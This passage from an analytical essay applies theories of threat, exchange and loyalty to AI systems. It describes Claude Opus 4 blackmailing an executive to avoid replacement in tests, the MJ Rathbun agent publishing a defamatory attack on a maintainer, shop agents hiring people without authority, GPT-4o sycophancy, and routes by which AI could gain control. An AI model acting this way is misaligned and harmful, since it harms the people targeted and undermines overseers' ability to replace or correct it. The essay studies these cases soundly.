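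Hryszko ran 3,000 trials on four models, changing how the instructions described the relationship between model and user but keeping the goals and constraints the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of coercive responses fell from 41.5 to 19.0 percent. When Gemini had no space to reason before answering, the rate fell by only about 7 percentage points instead of 22. The other three models produced too few coercive responses for a comparison.

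Hryszko attributes such behaviour to a conflict in training, which rewards a model both for pleasing users and for suspecting them. He argues that the model normally appeases people, and turns to coercion when appeasement can't prevent a shutdown. His experiment shows that the wording used to describe the relationship affects behaviour, at least for one model. It doesn't show that the conflict in training is the reason, because a model that simply played whatever character its instructions suggested would respond to the change in wording in much the same way.

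All these studies need a rule for deciding what counts as blackmail, and *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one for a similar shutdown scenario. A second model reads each response and classifies it as acceptance, professional appeal, deception, whistleblowing, a veiled threat or explicit blackmail. A response is explicit blackmail if the AI directly threatens to reveal private information unless it gets what it demands. In a professional appeal, the AI argues that keeping it would be good for the business. Rapoport complained that Boulding gave observers no procedure for recognising a threat. This rule supplies one for the clear cases, but veiled threats remain a matter of judgement because the reader has to infer the condition.

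### What changed in newer models

The 2025 rates no longer apply to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test.

Anthropic considered whether later stages of training had accidentally rewarded the earlier behaviour, or whether models had acquired it from the text they first learned from and later training had failed to remove it. The company now thinks the second explanation is largely right. Up to Claude 4, nearly all of its training for good conduct used ordinary chat conversations in which the model had no tools. When researchers ran a reduced version of this training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. This is some evidence against Hryszko's account, because training that created the conflict should have made coercion more common.

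Training on examples of a model resisting similar temptations reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including one for blackmail, only from 22 to 15 percent. When the researchers rewrote the same examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3 percent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

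The scenario gives a new Claude model the same reason to avoid replacement that it gave Opus 4, yet the blackmail rate has fallen from as much as 96 percent to zero. Staying in operation is useful for most goals in both cases, so that can't explain the difference. In the dispute about power-seeking, Thorstad points out that developers train their systems towards particular goals rather than drawing goals at random. That fits these results better than any argument based on counting possible goals.

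A perfect score is still limited evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios resembling the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. The blackmail scenario is also famous now, and a model might behave well because it recognises it. Anthropic's success with training material unlike the test makes recognition less likely to be the whole explanation. The company admits that its methods can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

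The zero result also applies only to Claude. Lynch and colleagues tested newer models from six developers in other simulated workplaces and found them secretly altering code, helping with fraud, mislabelling records and coaching people to disclose confidential information, none of which requires a threat.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun attacked a real person. It ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model tools and broad permission to act for its user. The agent had submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs. By the agent's measurements, the change cut the time for one operation by 36 percent, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

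Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the submission because he had meant the task for human contributors. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that the project requires a person to take part in new code contributions, to limit the burden on its volunteers. He had set this task aside to help beginners join the project, and spent longer describing it than he would have needed to write the code. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.

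The agent searched through Shambaugh's past contributions and published an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy because the project had accepted a smaller speed improvement from him. It then posted a link under its closed submission, with a comment in which it told Shambaugh to judge the code instead of the coder and accused him of prejudice (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a further post about the dispute, the agent called its article a "counterattack" and listed "research is weaponizable" among the lessons it had learned.

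The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later and described the project as a social experiment. According to the statement Shambaugh reproduces, the operator told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own schedule and write a blog. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator claims not to have started the attack or read the article before it was published. After the article drew criticism, the operator told the agent only to act more professionally, and left it running for six more days.

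The agent's personality came from SOUL.md, a plain-English file that described it as a "scientific programming God". The file included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, not stand down when right and not be "an asshole", but none to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh gives a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person wrote the article or prompted it by hand. The evidence for the first explanation is that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours, published the article eight hours into that stretch, and produced long posts containing invented facts faster than a person could have. But the operator's account is impossible to verify, and nobody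 outside has seen the full logs. Shambaugh is both the victim and the main investigator, but he sets out the evidence against his preferred explanation at some length, and his odds seem reasonable.

He argues that the exact explanation hardly matters, because an attack that takes little effort and can't be traced does the same damage either way. He is right about the danger to people like him. But if the operator ordered the attack, then a person used a tool to harm someone, and we learn little from the case about which methods an AI system would choose for itself.

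### Harm without a stated demand

The agent never told Shambaugh that it would publish an article if he rejected its code. He learned of the harm after making his decision, so fear of it could not have influenced that decision. In the experiments, by contrast, the blackmail message included both the harm and the condition.

Compared with his baseline, the attack looks more like a threat. If Shambaugh had never met the agent, it wouldn't have written an article about him, so in hindsight its submission resembles the robber's demand more than the shopkeeper's offer. But people can use this comparison to decide how to respond only if they know what will happen if they refuse. The article left Shambaugh worse off, but it gave him no reason to comply because he couldn't foresee it.

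In his 1983 article, Boulding defines violence broadly as deliberately making people worse off, and he treats malevolence and anger as sources of it separate from threat. A malevolent person benefits from seeing someone else suffer, while an angry one stops weighing consequences. Malevolence describes the agent's conduct better than anger does, whatever its internal state, because it drew up a list of next steps. However, the agent may only have reproduced the way people often respond to rejection online.

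The article could still have worked as a threat after publication. Lynch and colleagues interpret it as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision, and Shambaugh wrote that the agent had tried to "bully its way into your software". But it would be a threat only if giving in spared him something. The agent did not offer to remove the article, which it described as a permanent public record. It did plan to watch whether he "doubles down", to consider appealing to the other maintainers if the gatekeeping continued, and to document future incidents, which together amount to a vague promise of more trouble.

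The threat to other maintainers may have been more serious. When a tax office prosecutes one evader, it gives everyone else a reason to pay. Similarly, a volunteer who has read about Shambaugh may hesitate before rejecting an agent's code. There is no evidence yet that anyone has given in, and the agent apologised and made no further attacks. The incident is therefore best classed as retaliation that could gain threat power later if people come to expect more of it.

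The article also used integrative power. It appealed to the belief, common among open-source programmers, that code should be judged on its quality, and portrayed Shambaugh as having betrayed that belief. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally when people had followed a link directly to the agent's blog rather than reading his account or the full discussion.

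### Four ways to respond

Boulding distinguishes four main responses to a threat: submission, defiance, flight or other protection, and counter-threat. He gives walls and castles as examples of protection, and in his 1985 book he counts protection as a separate response from flight.

**Submission** is probably the most common response. Boulding thinks that a calculating victim compares what he would lose by giving in with the harm threatened, multiplied by the chance that the threatener will carry it out. Suppose the executive would pay $200,000 to avoid exposure, and keeping the old AI system would cost him $50,000. He should give in if he thinks the chance of exposure is above 25 percent. But the agent will still know about the affair afterwards. If he expects it to make the same demand four times, giving in will cost $200,000 in total, so he gains nothing even if exposure is otherwise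 certain. Shambaugh could have given in by reopening the code submission and accepting it, but he did neither.

**Defiance** means refusing and accepting the consequences. The threatener must then either carry out the threat or drop it. Shambaugh kept the submission closed and spent hours that same day writing a public reply. The executive could replace the agent anyway, or tell his family about the affair first, leaving the agent nothing to reveal.

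**Flight and protection** reduce the threatener's ability to do harm. Boulding observes that harmful things, like goods, take resources to transport, so people have often escaped threats by moving away. Moving away doesn't help against an article on the internet, which reaches readers anywhere with almost no effort. Shambaugh relied instead on protection, having already removed his personal details from the databases of companies that sell them, frozen his credit reports and learned how such agents work. He doubts that the next thousand victims will be as well prepared. For a company, the best protection is to deny an agent access to private emails it doesn't need.

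**Counter-threat**, for which Boulding's main example is nuclear deterrence, is the hardest response to use against an AI agent. The executive's natural counter-threat is to shut the agent down, but he already plans to do that, so the threat would add nothing. Shambaugh also had little to threaten the agent with. He points out that it is easy to copy and has no lasting reputation to lose. Its operator could face legal or social consequences, but only if identified. He therefore wants rules that would make agents identifiable and their operators traceable and liable. The threat of punishment could then also deter operators before they release an agent.

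Gomez's escalation channel gives the agent an alternative before it makes a threat, so it falls outside these responses. Its success in the experiment suggests that companies may do better to give their systems an accepted way to object than to prepare employees to resist blackmail.

### What a threat needs in order to work

Boulding's account implies that a threat succeeds only if the victim believes it and knows both what the threatener wants and what will happen if they don't comply. The victim is more likely to believe the threat if the threatener would lose little by carrying it out. For the threat to last, the victim must also grant the threatener some legitimacy.

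AI agents easily meet the condition that a threat take little effort or risk to make. An agent can send an email or publish an article in seconds, and it does not risk prison as a human blackmailer would. It can search years of a person's work for the most damaging material. It does not need a real secret either, since the agent that attacked the maintainer included invented facts in its posts.

The threat's credibility is less clear, because revealing the affair won't save the agent once the executive has refused. A human blackmailer might reveal it anyway to frighten future victims, but an agent about to be replaced won't have any. The executive may also be able to switch the agent off before it acts. He should therefore believe the threat only if he thinks the agent would retaliate even with nothing to gain. The attack on Shambaugh can make other agents' threats more believable, because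 it shows people that an agent may do real harm to someone who frustrates it.

The blackmail in the experiments was specific, since it named both the secret and what the target had to do to keep it from being revealed. A veiled threat lets the agent deny that it meant harm, but Boulding argues that vague threats are less likely to produce submission or a bargain. The attack on Shambaugh was vague because he had no way of knowing whether accepting the code would end the matter or lead the same agent to send more.

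Legitimacy is the hardest condition for an AI agent to meet. Unlike a bandit, the blackmailing agent needs legitimacy, because it is trying to stay in operation and the executive could reverse his decision on any later day. He would have good reason to look for a way out, and could expect sympathy from colleagues if he found one. MJ Rathbun did somewhat better by presenting itself as the victim of discrimination, which won it supporters that an open blackmailer probably would not have had.

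### How a threat exposes the agent

A threat also reveals the agent's intentions. The executive may have thought the agent was an ordinary office tool until he received the message. Afterwards he knows that it has read his emails, opposes its replacement and is willing to harm him, and he has this in writing. Even if he gives in, he can warn others or quietly prepare to remove it. A model that secretly altered code would give its overseers no such warning.

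MJ Rathbun drew attention to itself in the same way. It linked to the attack in a public comment, outsiders could reconstruct what it had done hour by hour from its activity records, and the publicity eventually led its operator to come forward. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's account on GitHub, where it had submitted its code, soon became inactive. But the operator stayed anonymous. An agent that makes threats can therefore lose its position while the person responsible for it loses almost nothing.

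This puts threats at a disadvantage that the data centre scores did not reflect, because that model allowed the agent only one attempt. In practice, an overseer who turned down an offer or a friendly appeal might well leave the agent running. If the agent could try once more with the same 60 percent chance of success, its overall chance would rise to 84 percent (1 − 0.4²). An agent whose blackmail had failed would probably not get a second attempt.

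## Exchange: AI agents that run shops and trade

Trade has an advantage over threats as a route to control because an AI can try again after a refusal, and because businesses already want AI agents to buy and sell for them. The best-documented attempt to use an AI agent this way is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

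### Project Vend

The first report, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, appeared in June 2025 and describes about a month of trading. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. Its customers were Anthropic employees, and it dealt with them over Slack. Under its instructions, it had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

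Claudius sold real goods to real customers, but it needed people for anything physical. Staff from Andon Labs restocked and inspected the shop for an hourly fee. Because Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails, they also acted as its wholesaler without telling it.

The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and turned down requests for dangerous ones, but it lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, for a time told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and charged $3 for a cola that employees could take free from the fridge next door. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When a customer pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its employee discount, Claudius announced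 that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The discounts show that the customers had more power over the agent than it had over them. Claudius controlled the prices and the stock but gave way to people who kept asking. Anthropic suspects that the agent's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. Customers often got what they wanted by appealing to its readiness to please, which in Boulding's terms is not exchange.

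Claudius once tried to use its own bargaining position. It had imagined a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Threatening to take one's business elsewhere is the normal way to put pressure on a trading partner, and unlike blackmail, carrying out the threat leaves the partner no worse off than if the two had never traded. But Claudius had no alternative, because Andon Labs provided its labour and, unknown to Claudius, its goods as well.

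Other agents did no better at first. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help.

Anthropic published a second *Project Vend* report in December 2025. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still had no way to make payments itself, so a person had to approve every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

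Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

The agents also poorly understood what they were allowed to do. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them $10 an hour to act as a security guard. That is below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. After a muddled vote on what to call the manager, Claudius treated an employee named Mihir as the shop's chief executive, and the people running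 the experiment had to remove him.

Journalists at the Wall Street Journal, who had agreed to test the system in their newsroom, persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

### Shops on the high street

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose the stock, the prices and the opening hours. An SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found no other customers when he arrived on a sunny weekday afternoon. He reported that Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September. At that rate, the remaining money would last less than eight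 months.

Luna has been more successful at getting people to work. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Luna found painters through the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also interviewed candidates for jobs in the shop, and did not always tell them that it was an AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent at a café Andon Labs runs in Stockholm advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers by itself. The baristas have since had to deal with its purchases. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and that staff display such orders to customers on a shelf labelled "Hall of Shame".

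In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) shows that little of the decision came from the agent. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, and it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was suitable. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thought a human manager would have acted much sooner.

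Andon Labs employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay, so nobody's livelihood depends only on Luna's judgement. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes disregards Luna's requests to go and look for things in the back room, since nobody would then be watching the shop. He can do this because his wages come from Andon Labs rather than Luna.

### From earning to control

Trade could give an agent control in four steps, none of which requires anyone to act against their will. The agent earns more than it spends, keeps the surplus as money or property, pays people to do what it can't do itself, and eventually supplies something that its customers can't get from anyone else.

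Existing agents have made uneven progress along this path. Claudius eventually earned a profit, with friendly customers and a lot of human help, while Luna is still losing money. Neither owns what it earns. Agents have got further with hiring than with earning. Luna and the café's agent have found people willing to work on their instructions, though a company pays them. None of these agents is close to the last step, because their customers have alternatives. Anthropic's employees had a free fridge next to Claudius's, and Luna's customers can buy candles elsewhere in San Francisco.

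These results are weak, but they come from small experiments with particular models, and Claudius improved a good deal within a year. Anthropic notes that AI managers would only need to be competitive with people at a lower cost for businesses to adopt them.

### When a supplier has power

The last step matters most because a shopkeeper whose customers can go elsewhere controls very little, however rich the shop. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, explains why. Emerson, a sociologist, objected to calling a person powerful without saying over whom, because the same person can dominate one neighbour and defer to another. He located power in the relationship between two parties and stated it as an equation:

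power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A can provide or withhold, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson says that only observation can settle exactly how these two factors combine. He measures A's power by the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome.

Suppose an AI agent takes a bakery's orders and plans its deliveries. The work is worth $1,000 a week to the bakery and the agent charges $300, so the bakery gains $700. If nobody else can do the work, the baker will accept any further demand that costs her less than $700 a week. The agent might ask for a higher price, but it could also ask her to hand over her customer records or stop supplying a café that competes with one of its other clients.

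Now suppose two more suppliers offer the same service at the same price. Changing suppliers takes $520 worth of effort, or $10 a week spread over a year. The baker will refuse any demand that costs her more than $10 a week.

| Situation | Weekly gain from staying | Weekly gain from the best alternative | Largest demand she would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | $700 | $0 | $700 |
| Three suppliers | $700 | $690 | $10 |
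| One supplier, service worth twice as much | $1,700 | $0 | $1,700 |
| Three suppliers, service worth twice as much | $1,700 | $1,690 | $10 |

The agent does the same work in every row. Doubling the value of its service adds $1,000 to its power when it is the only supplier, but adds nothing when it has two equally good rivals. Usefulness alone therefore doesn't give an agent control over its customers.

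The three suppliers must also be independent of one another. If all three were copies of one model and made the same demand, the baker would be back in the situation described in the first row. Anthropic worries that agents built on similar models may go wrong at the same time for similar reasons. A customer could then lose her alternatives even if the agents had not agreed on anything.

The agent also depends on the baker, who pays it $300 a week, but if it has 500 such customers, losing her would cost it 0.2 percent of its revenue. Emerson lists four ways the weaker side can restore the balance. The baker can learn to want the service less, for example by going back to taking orders on paper. She can find another supplier. She can make herself more valuable to the agent, perhaps by recommending it to others. Or she can band together with the other customers, so that the agent has no one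 else to sell to and stands to lose $150,000 a week instead of $300.

Emerson also points out that this kind of power can exist unseen, because it shows only when one party demands something the other would rather not do. An agent that has never made an unwelcome demand may already be in a position to make one. This is hard to detect from the agent's behaviour, but a customer can find out by asking herself what she would do if it stopped work tomorrow.

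Whether an agent's offer is an exchange or a threat may change over the years. When the baker first hired the agent, turning it down would have left her where she was. Since then, the assistant who planned the deliveries has left, and nobody remembers how he did it. If the agent now says it will stop work unless she accepts new terms, refusing would leave her worse off than if she had never dealt with it. By the test that separates the shopkeeper from the robber, its offer is close to a threat, although nobody has lied to her or forced her to do anything. If most businesses were in her position, the whole economy would depend on such agents.

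### How much the veto protects

In Boulding's account, either side can veto an exchange that would not leave it feeling better off. This veto is the main reason to prefer an agent that trades to one that threatens. But people can let somebody else use their veto, and it protects them only from deals they recognise as bad. An experiment by Anthropic illustrates both weaknesses.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each agent had a budget of $100 and instructions based on a short interview with its owner. Once trading began, the agents negotiated in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting anyone. They agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, which he would presumably have vetoed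 if asked.

The researchers also ran three parallel versions of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of these, Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, replaced Claude Opus 4.5 for about half the employees. For the same items across all four versions, Opus earned $2.68 more on average than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences were roughly 12 or 13 percent. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

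The employees didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no reliable difference. These were colleagues trading things they mostly wanted to get rid of, and people might watch more closely if they were selling a house. But every deal would pass Boulding's test, and the side with the better agent still came out ahead on average. An agent trading for itself could grow rich the same way without giving anyone a reason to object.

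### Trading without owning anything

To grow rich, however, an agent would have to be able to own something, since exchange depends on accepted property rights. Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market". It comes close to operating the shop, though Moneywise reports that the company's staff still approve significant purchases. But it doesn't own the shop, because the law doesn't recognise an AI agent as an owner. Petersson and his co-founder had to sign the lease themselves, and when a customer buys a candle, the legal seller is the company.

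Whoever owns an agent's money can veto anything the agent does with it. Andon Labs could cancel Luna's card at any time, and Luna would have no claim against the company. The agent also can't offer its trading partners much security, because they can't sue it for breaking a promise and have to rely on the company behind it. The agent's lack of ownership is a considerable safeguard against the route to control that begins with earning, since the second step fails if the surplus belongs to someone else.

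An AI agent's inability to own property is not a complete safeguard, because the agent can still do a good deal with property it controls, just as an embezzling treasurer can spend a charity's funds without owning them. If an owner habitually approves whatever the agent proposes, the owner's veto doesn't constrain it in practice. An agent could also pay somebody to hold property on its behalf, but that person could keep the property and the agent couldn't go to court to recover it. To prevent this, the agent would need another kind of power over the person, such as a threat or the person's loyalty. Anthropic says that no policy or legal framework yet exists for AI models that transact on people's behalf, so these limits may change.

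If the law let agents own property, they could gain a great deal without violence. Boulding writes that the distribution of property can change enormously within a generation if some people's holdings grow much faster than others'. Suppose AI agents owned 1 percent of a city's businesses by value, and their holdings grew by 20 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 percent. After 25 years they would own nearly a third.

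Boulding thought buying people out was usually better than fighting them. His examples are the land reforms in Japan after 1870 and Taiwan after 1945, which paid off the old landlords instead of killing them. This gave the landlords less reason to resist, and an AI system that bought what it wanted would meet less resistance for the same reason. But Boulding adds that when enough people think property is unjustly distributed, they may be tempted to change this by violence or threat. A city that had sold a third of its businesses to AI systems might well want those businesses back, and the AI systems would then need the protection of the law.

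### Would an advanced AI need dominance?

According to one argument in AI alignment, highly capable systems would rely on bargaining and know-how and have little use for dominance. The argument illustrates these three kinds of power with three people. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had dominance. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to him, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more than those they had brought, so his rank didn't make him a strong bargainer. Kevin Systrom had bargaining power after he and his co-founder sold Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, though the company had only 13 employees for him to command. Benjamin Jesty, an English farmer, had know-how. In 1774 he protected his wife and children from smallpox by deliberately infecting them with cowpox. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that year and could not have bought Jesty's remedy, because hardly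 anyone knew of it and few people could have told it from the many false cures.

According to this argument, dominance is a shortcut that evolved in animals of limited intelligence, because a settled ranking saves them from fighting over every meal. A more capable agent could work out what it stood to gain or lose, so it would have less need of a ranking. It could buy almost anything that people sell, and use its skill at solving unfamiliar problems to get what nobody yet knows how to supply. An AI system that took over the world might therefore simply be rich and very good at getting things done, rather than at the top of a hierarchy, as people tend to picture it.

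Bargaining power corresponds to Boulding's exchange. Dominance, meaning rank like the emperor's, combines threat with a kind of legitimacy, because those of lower rank accept their place. Jesty's know-how belongs to what Bales calls power-to, because it is not a way of getting other people to act. The argument does not treat loyalty or affection as a separate category.

A critic replies that dominance will stay important because defence, law, taxation and public spending depend on it, and more intelligent agents will need these as much as we do. The critic also argues that know-how will count for less as intelligence becomes cheap, because the right idea will always be available to anyone who wants it. Emerson's rule supports the point about know-how, since an agent gains no power by supplying what everybody can get elsewhere. In a small illustration from Project Deal, sellers represented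 by Opus got an average of $24.18 from buyers represented by Haiku, but $18.63 from buyers who also had Opus.

Boulding's view that taxes and property both rest partly on threats also supports the first point. But traders don't all have to make threats themselves. A baker doesn't need to guard her shop with a gun, because the police and the courts protect it. An AI system could likewise achieve its goals by bargaining as long as someone else enforced its agreements, so the original argument may be right about how it would behave from day to day.

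The critic is right about what that behaviour depends on, and this is a particular problem for an agent that cannot own anything. If a court froze the accounts it was using, the agent could not release them through skill at bargaining. It would have to persuade people with legal authority to act for it, or find a way to resist them.

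## Loyalty: the users who opposed the withdrawal of GPT-4o

An AI agent that can't own anything depends on people who will act for it. In August 2025, thousands of people acted for OpenAI's model GPT-4o by opposing its removal from ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. The model had neither threatened nor paid them. Many said they trusted or loved it, so its power over them was integrative, the kind Boulding ranked highest.

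### Two attempts to retire a model

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no transition period. The older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and existing conversations reopened in GPT-5.

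Protests began within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and said the company would watch usage to decide how long to support it. On 12 August OpenAI returned the model to the menu for everyone on a paid plan. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* lists plans from $20 to $200 a month. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI removed the model again.

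In a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces, Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models they depended on had been a mistake. He told Platformer that OpenAI had expected nearly everyone to welcome the upgrade. He also said that only a very small percentage of users had intense relationships with a model, and that he had felt no grief himself.

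On 29 January 2026, OpenAI made its second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o, announcing that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). The company said it had restored the model after the first attempt because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of newer models and given users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also reported that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

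In spring 2025 OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even 0.1 percent of users would be half a million people. The share was also higher among those who could choose GPT-4o, because only paying users had that option. If one user in twenty paid, that share would be 2 percent.

The campaign against the retirement was larger than the first one. Small (2026) reports more than 21,000 signatures on a petition, and Wu's daily count of posts with the hashtag #keep4o peaked around the day of the retirement. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users began building their own versions. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement anyway. Software developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but according to Wu the company removed the version closest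 to the one in ChatGPT four days later. The most recent fixed version dates from November 2024.

### What users said they were losing

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Some users had given their version of GPT-4o a name and did not believe it could survive in another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. A user who ran a creative business called the model a partner and its removal without notice a huge blow.

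Other accounts are similar. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) describes a Japanese user who cried all morning and asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again. In February 2026 a woman told the BBC that she was in tears over the "death" of Barry, her AI husband.

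Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent argued that OpenAI had treated users unfairly or ignored their rights, and 28 percent argued that nothing else was an adequate replacement. A post could count towards two of these categories.

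Everyone in both samples chose to post under a campaign's hashtag, so the samples are weak evidence about the average user. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, while the 6,270 accounts in Wu's sample posted about ten times each. Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts, and has so far checked only the classification of reasons. For that check, one person and five models classified 200 posts, and their answers agreed reasonably well on the main reasons. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to what campaigners cared about.

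*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the common complaint that newer models were cold and concluded that the difference was not a loss of empathy. It suggests interpreting the campaign as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capabilities. This seems too simple, because a person who has spent a year learning to get good work out of one model has a reason to object when it vanishes overnight, even if its successor is just as good. But the finding suggests that some users missed a familiar companion more than any quality an outsider could measure.

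### Why the protest worked only once

GPT-4o's supporters had no authority over OpenAI, but many paid it every month. OpenAI restored the model only to paying customers and later credited feedback from Plus and Pro subscribers. Loyalty and exchange were therefore probably both at work. Users defended GPT-4o because they were attached to it, and OpenAI gave way at least partly to keep them as paying customers. OpenAI might not have restored a model whose users were equally devoted but paid nothing.

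By February OpenAI depended on these users less. Most people had moved to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had made warmer, partly in response to the first protest. GPT-4o had also become a liability. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved* reports that a California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company, some of them over suicides by ChatGPT users. Several wrongful-death suits mention GPT-4o, according to Small. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the lawsuits, so nobody outside the company knows how much they mattered. Usage, the alternatives and the legal risk had all changed, so it's impossible to tell from this episode which of these changes explains OpenAI's decision.

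Threatening to leave for a competitor also had little appeal for the most devoted users. Lai argues that they saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's system, so no other company could offer it. Only 2.3 percent of the posts Wu examined were mainly about alternatives. These users could still cancel their subscriptions, but while GPT-4o was available, cancelling meant giving it up.

No known evidence shows that GPT-4o sought any of this support. It avoided replacement for 190 days, apparently without trying, whereas Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail to avoid replacement in Anthropic's fictional office scenario. But GPT-4o gained very little control. Its supporters decided what to demand and when to protest, and they wanted the model to keep talking to them. An agent that could direct such a campaign towards its own ends would have much more power than GPT-4o.

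### How users' approval can produce attachment

A model can become very good at winning people's affection without planning to. OpenAI's account of a failed update to GPT-4o shows how this could happen. The update, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty. The model also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

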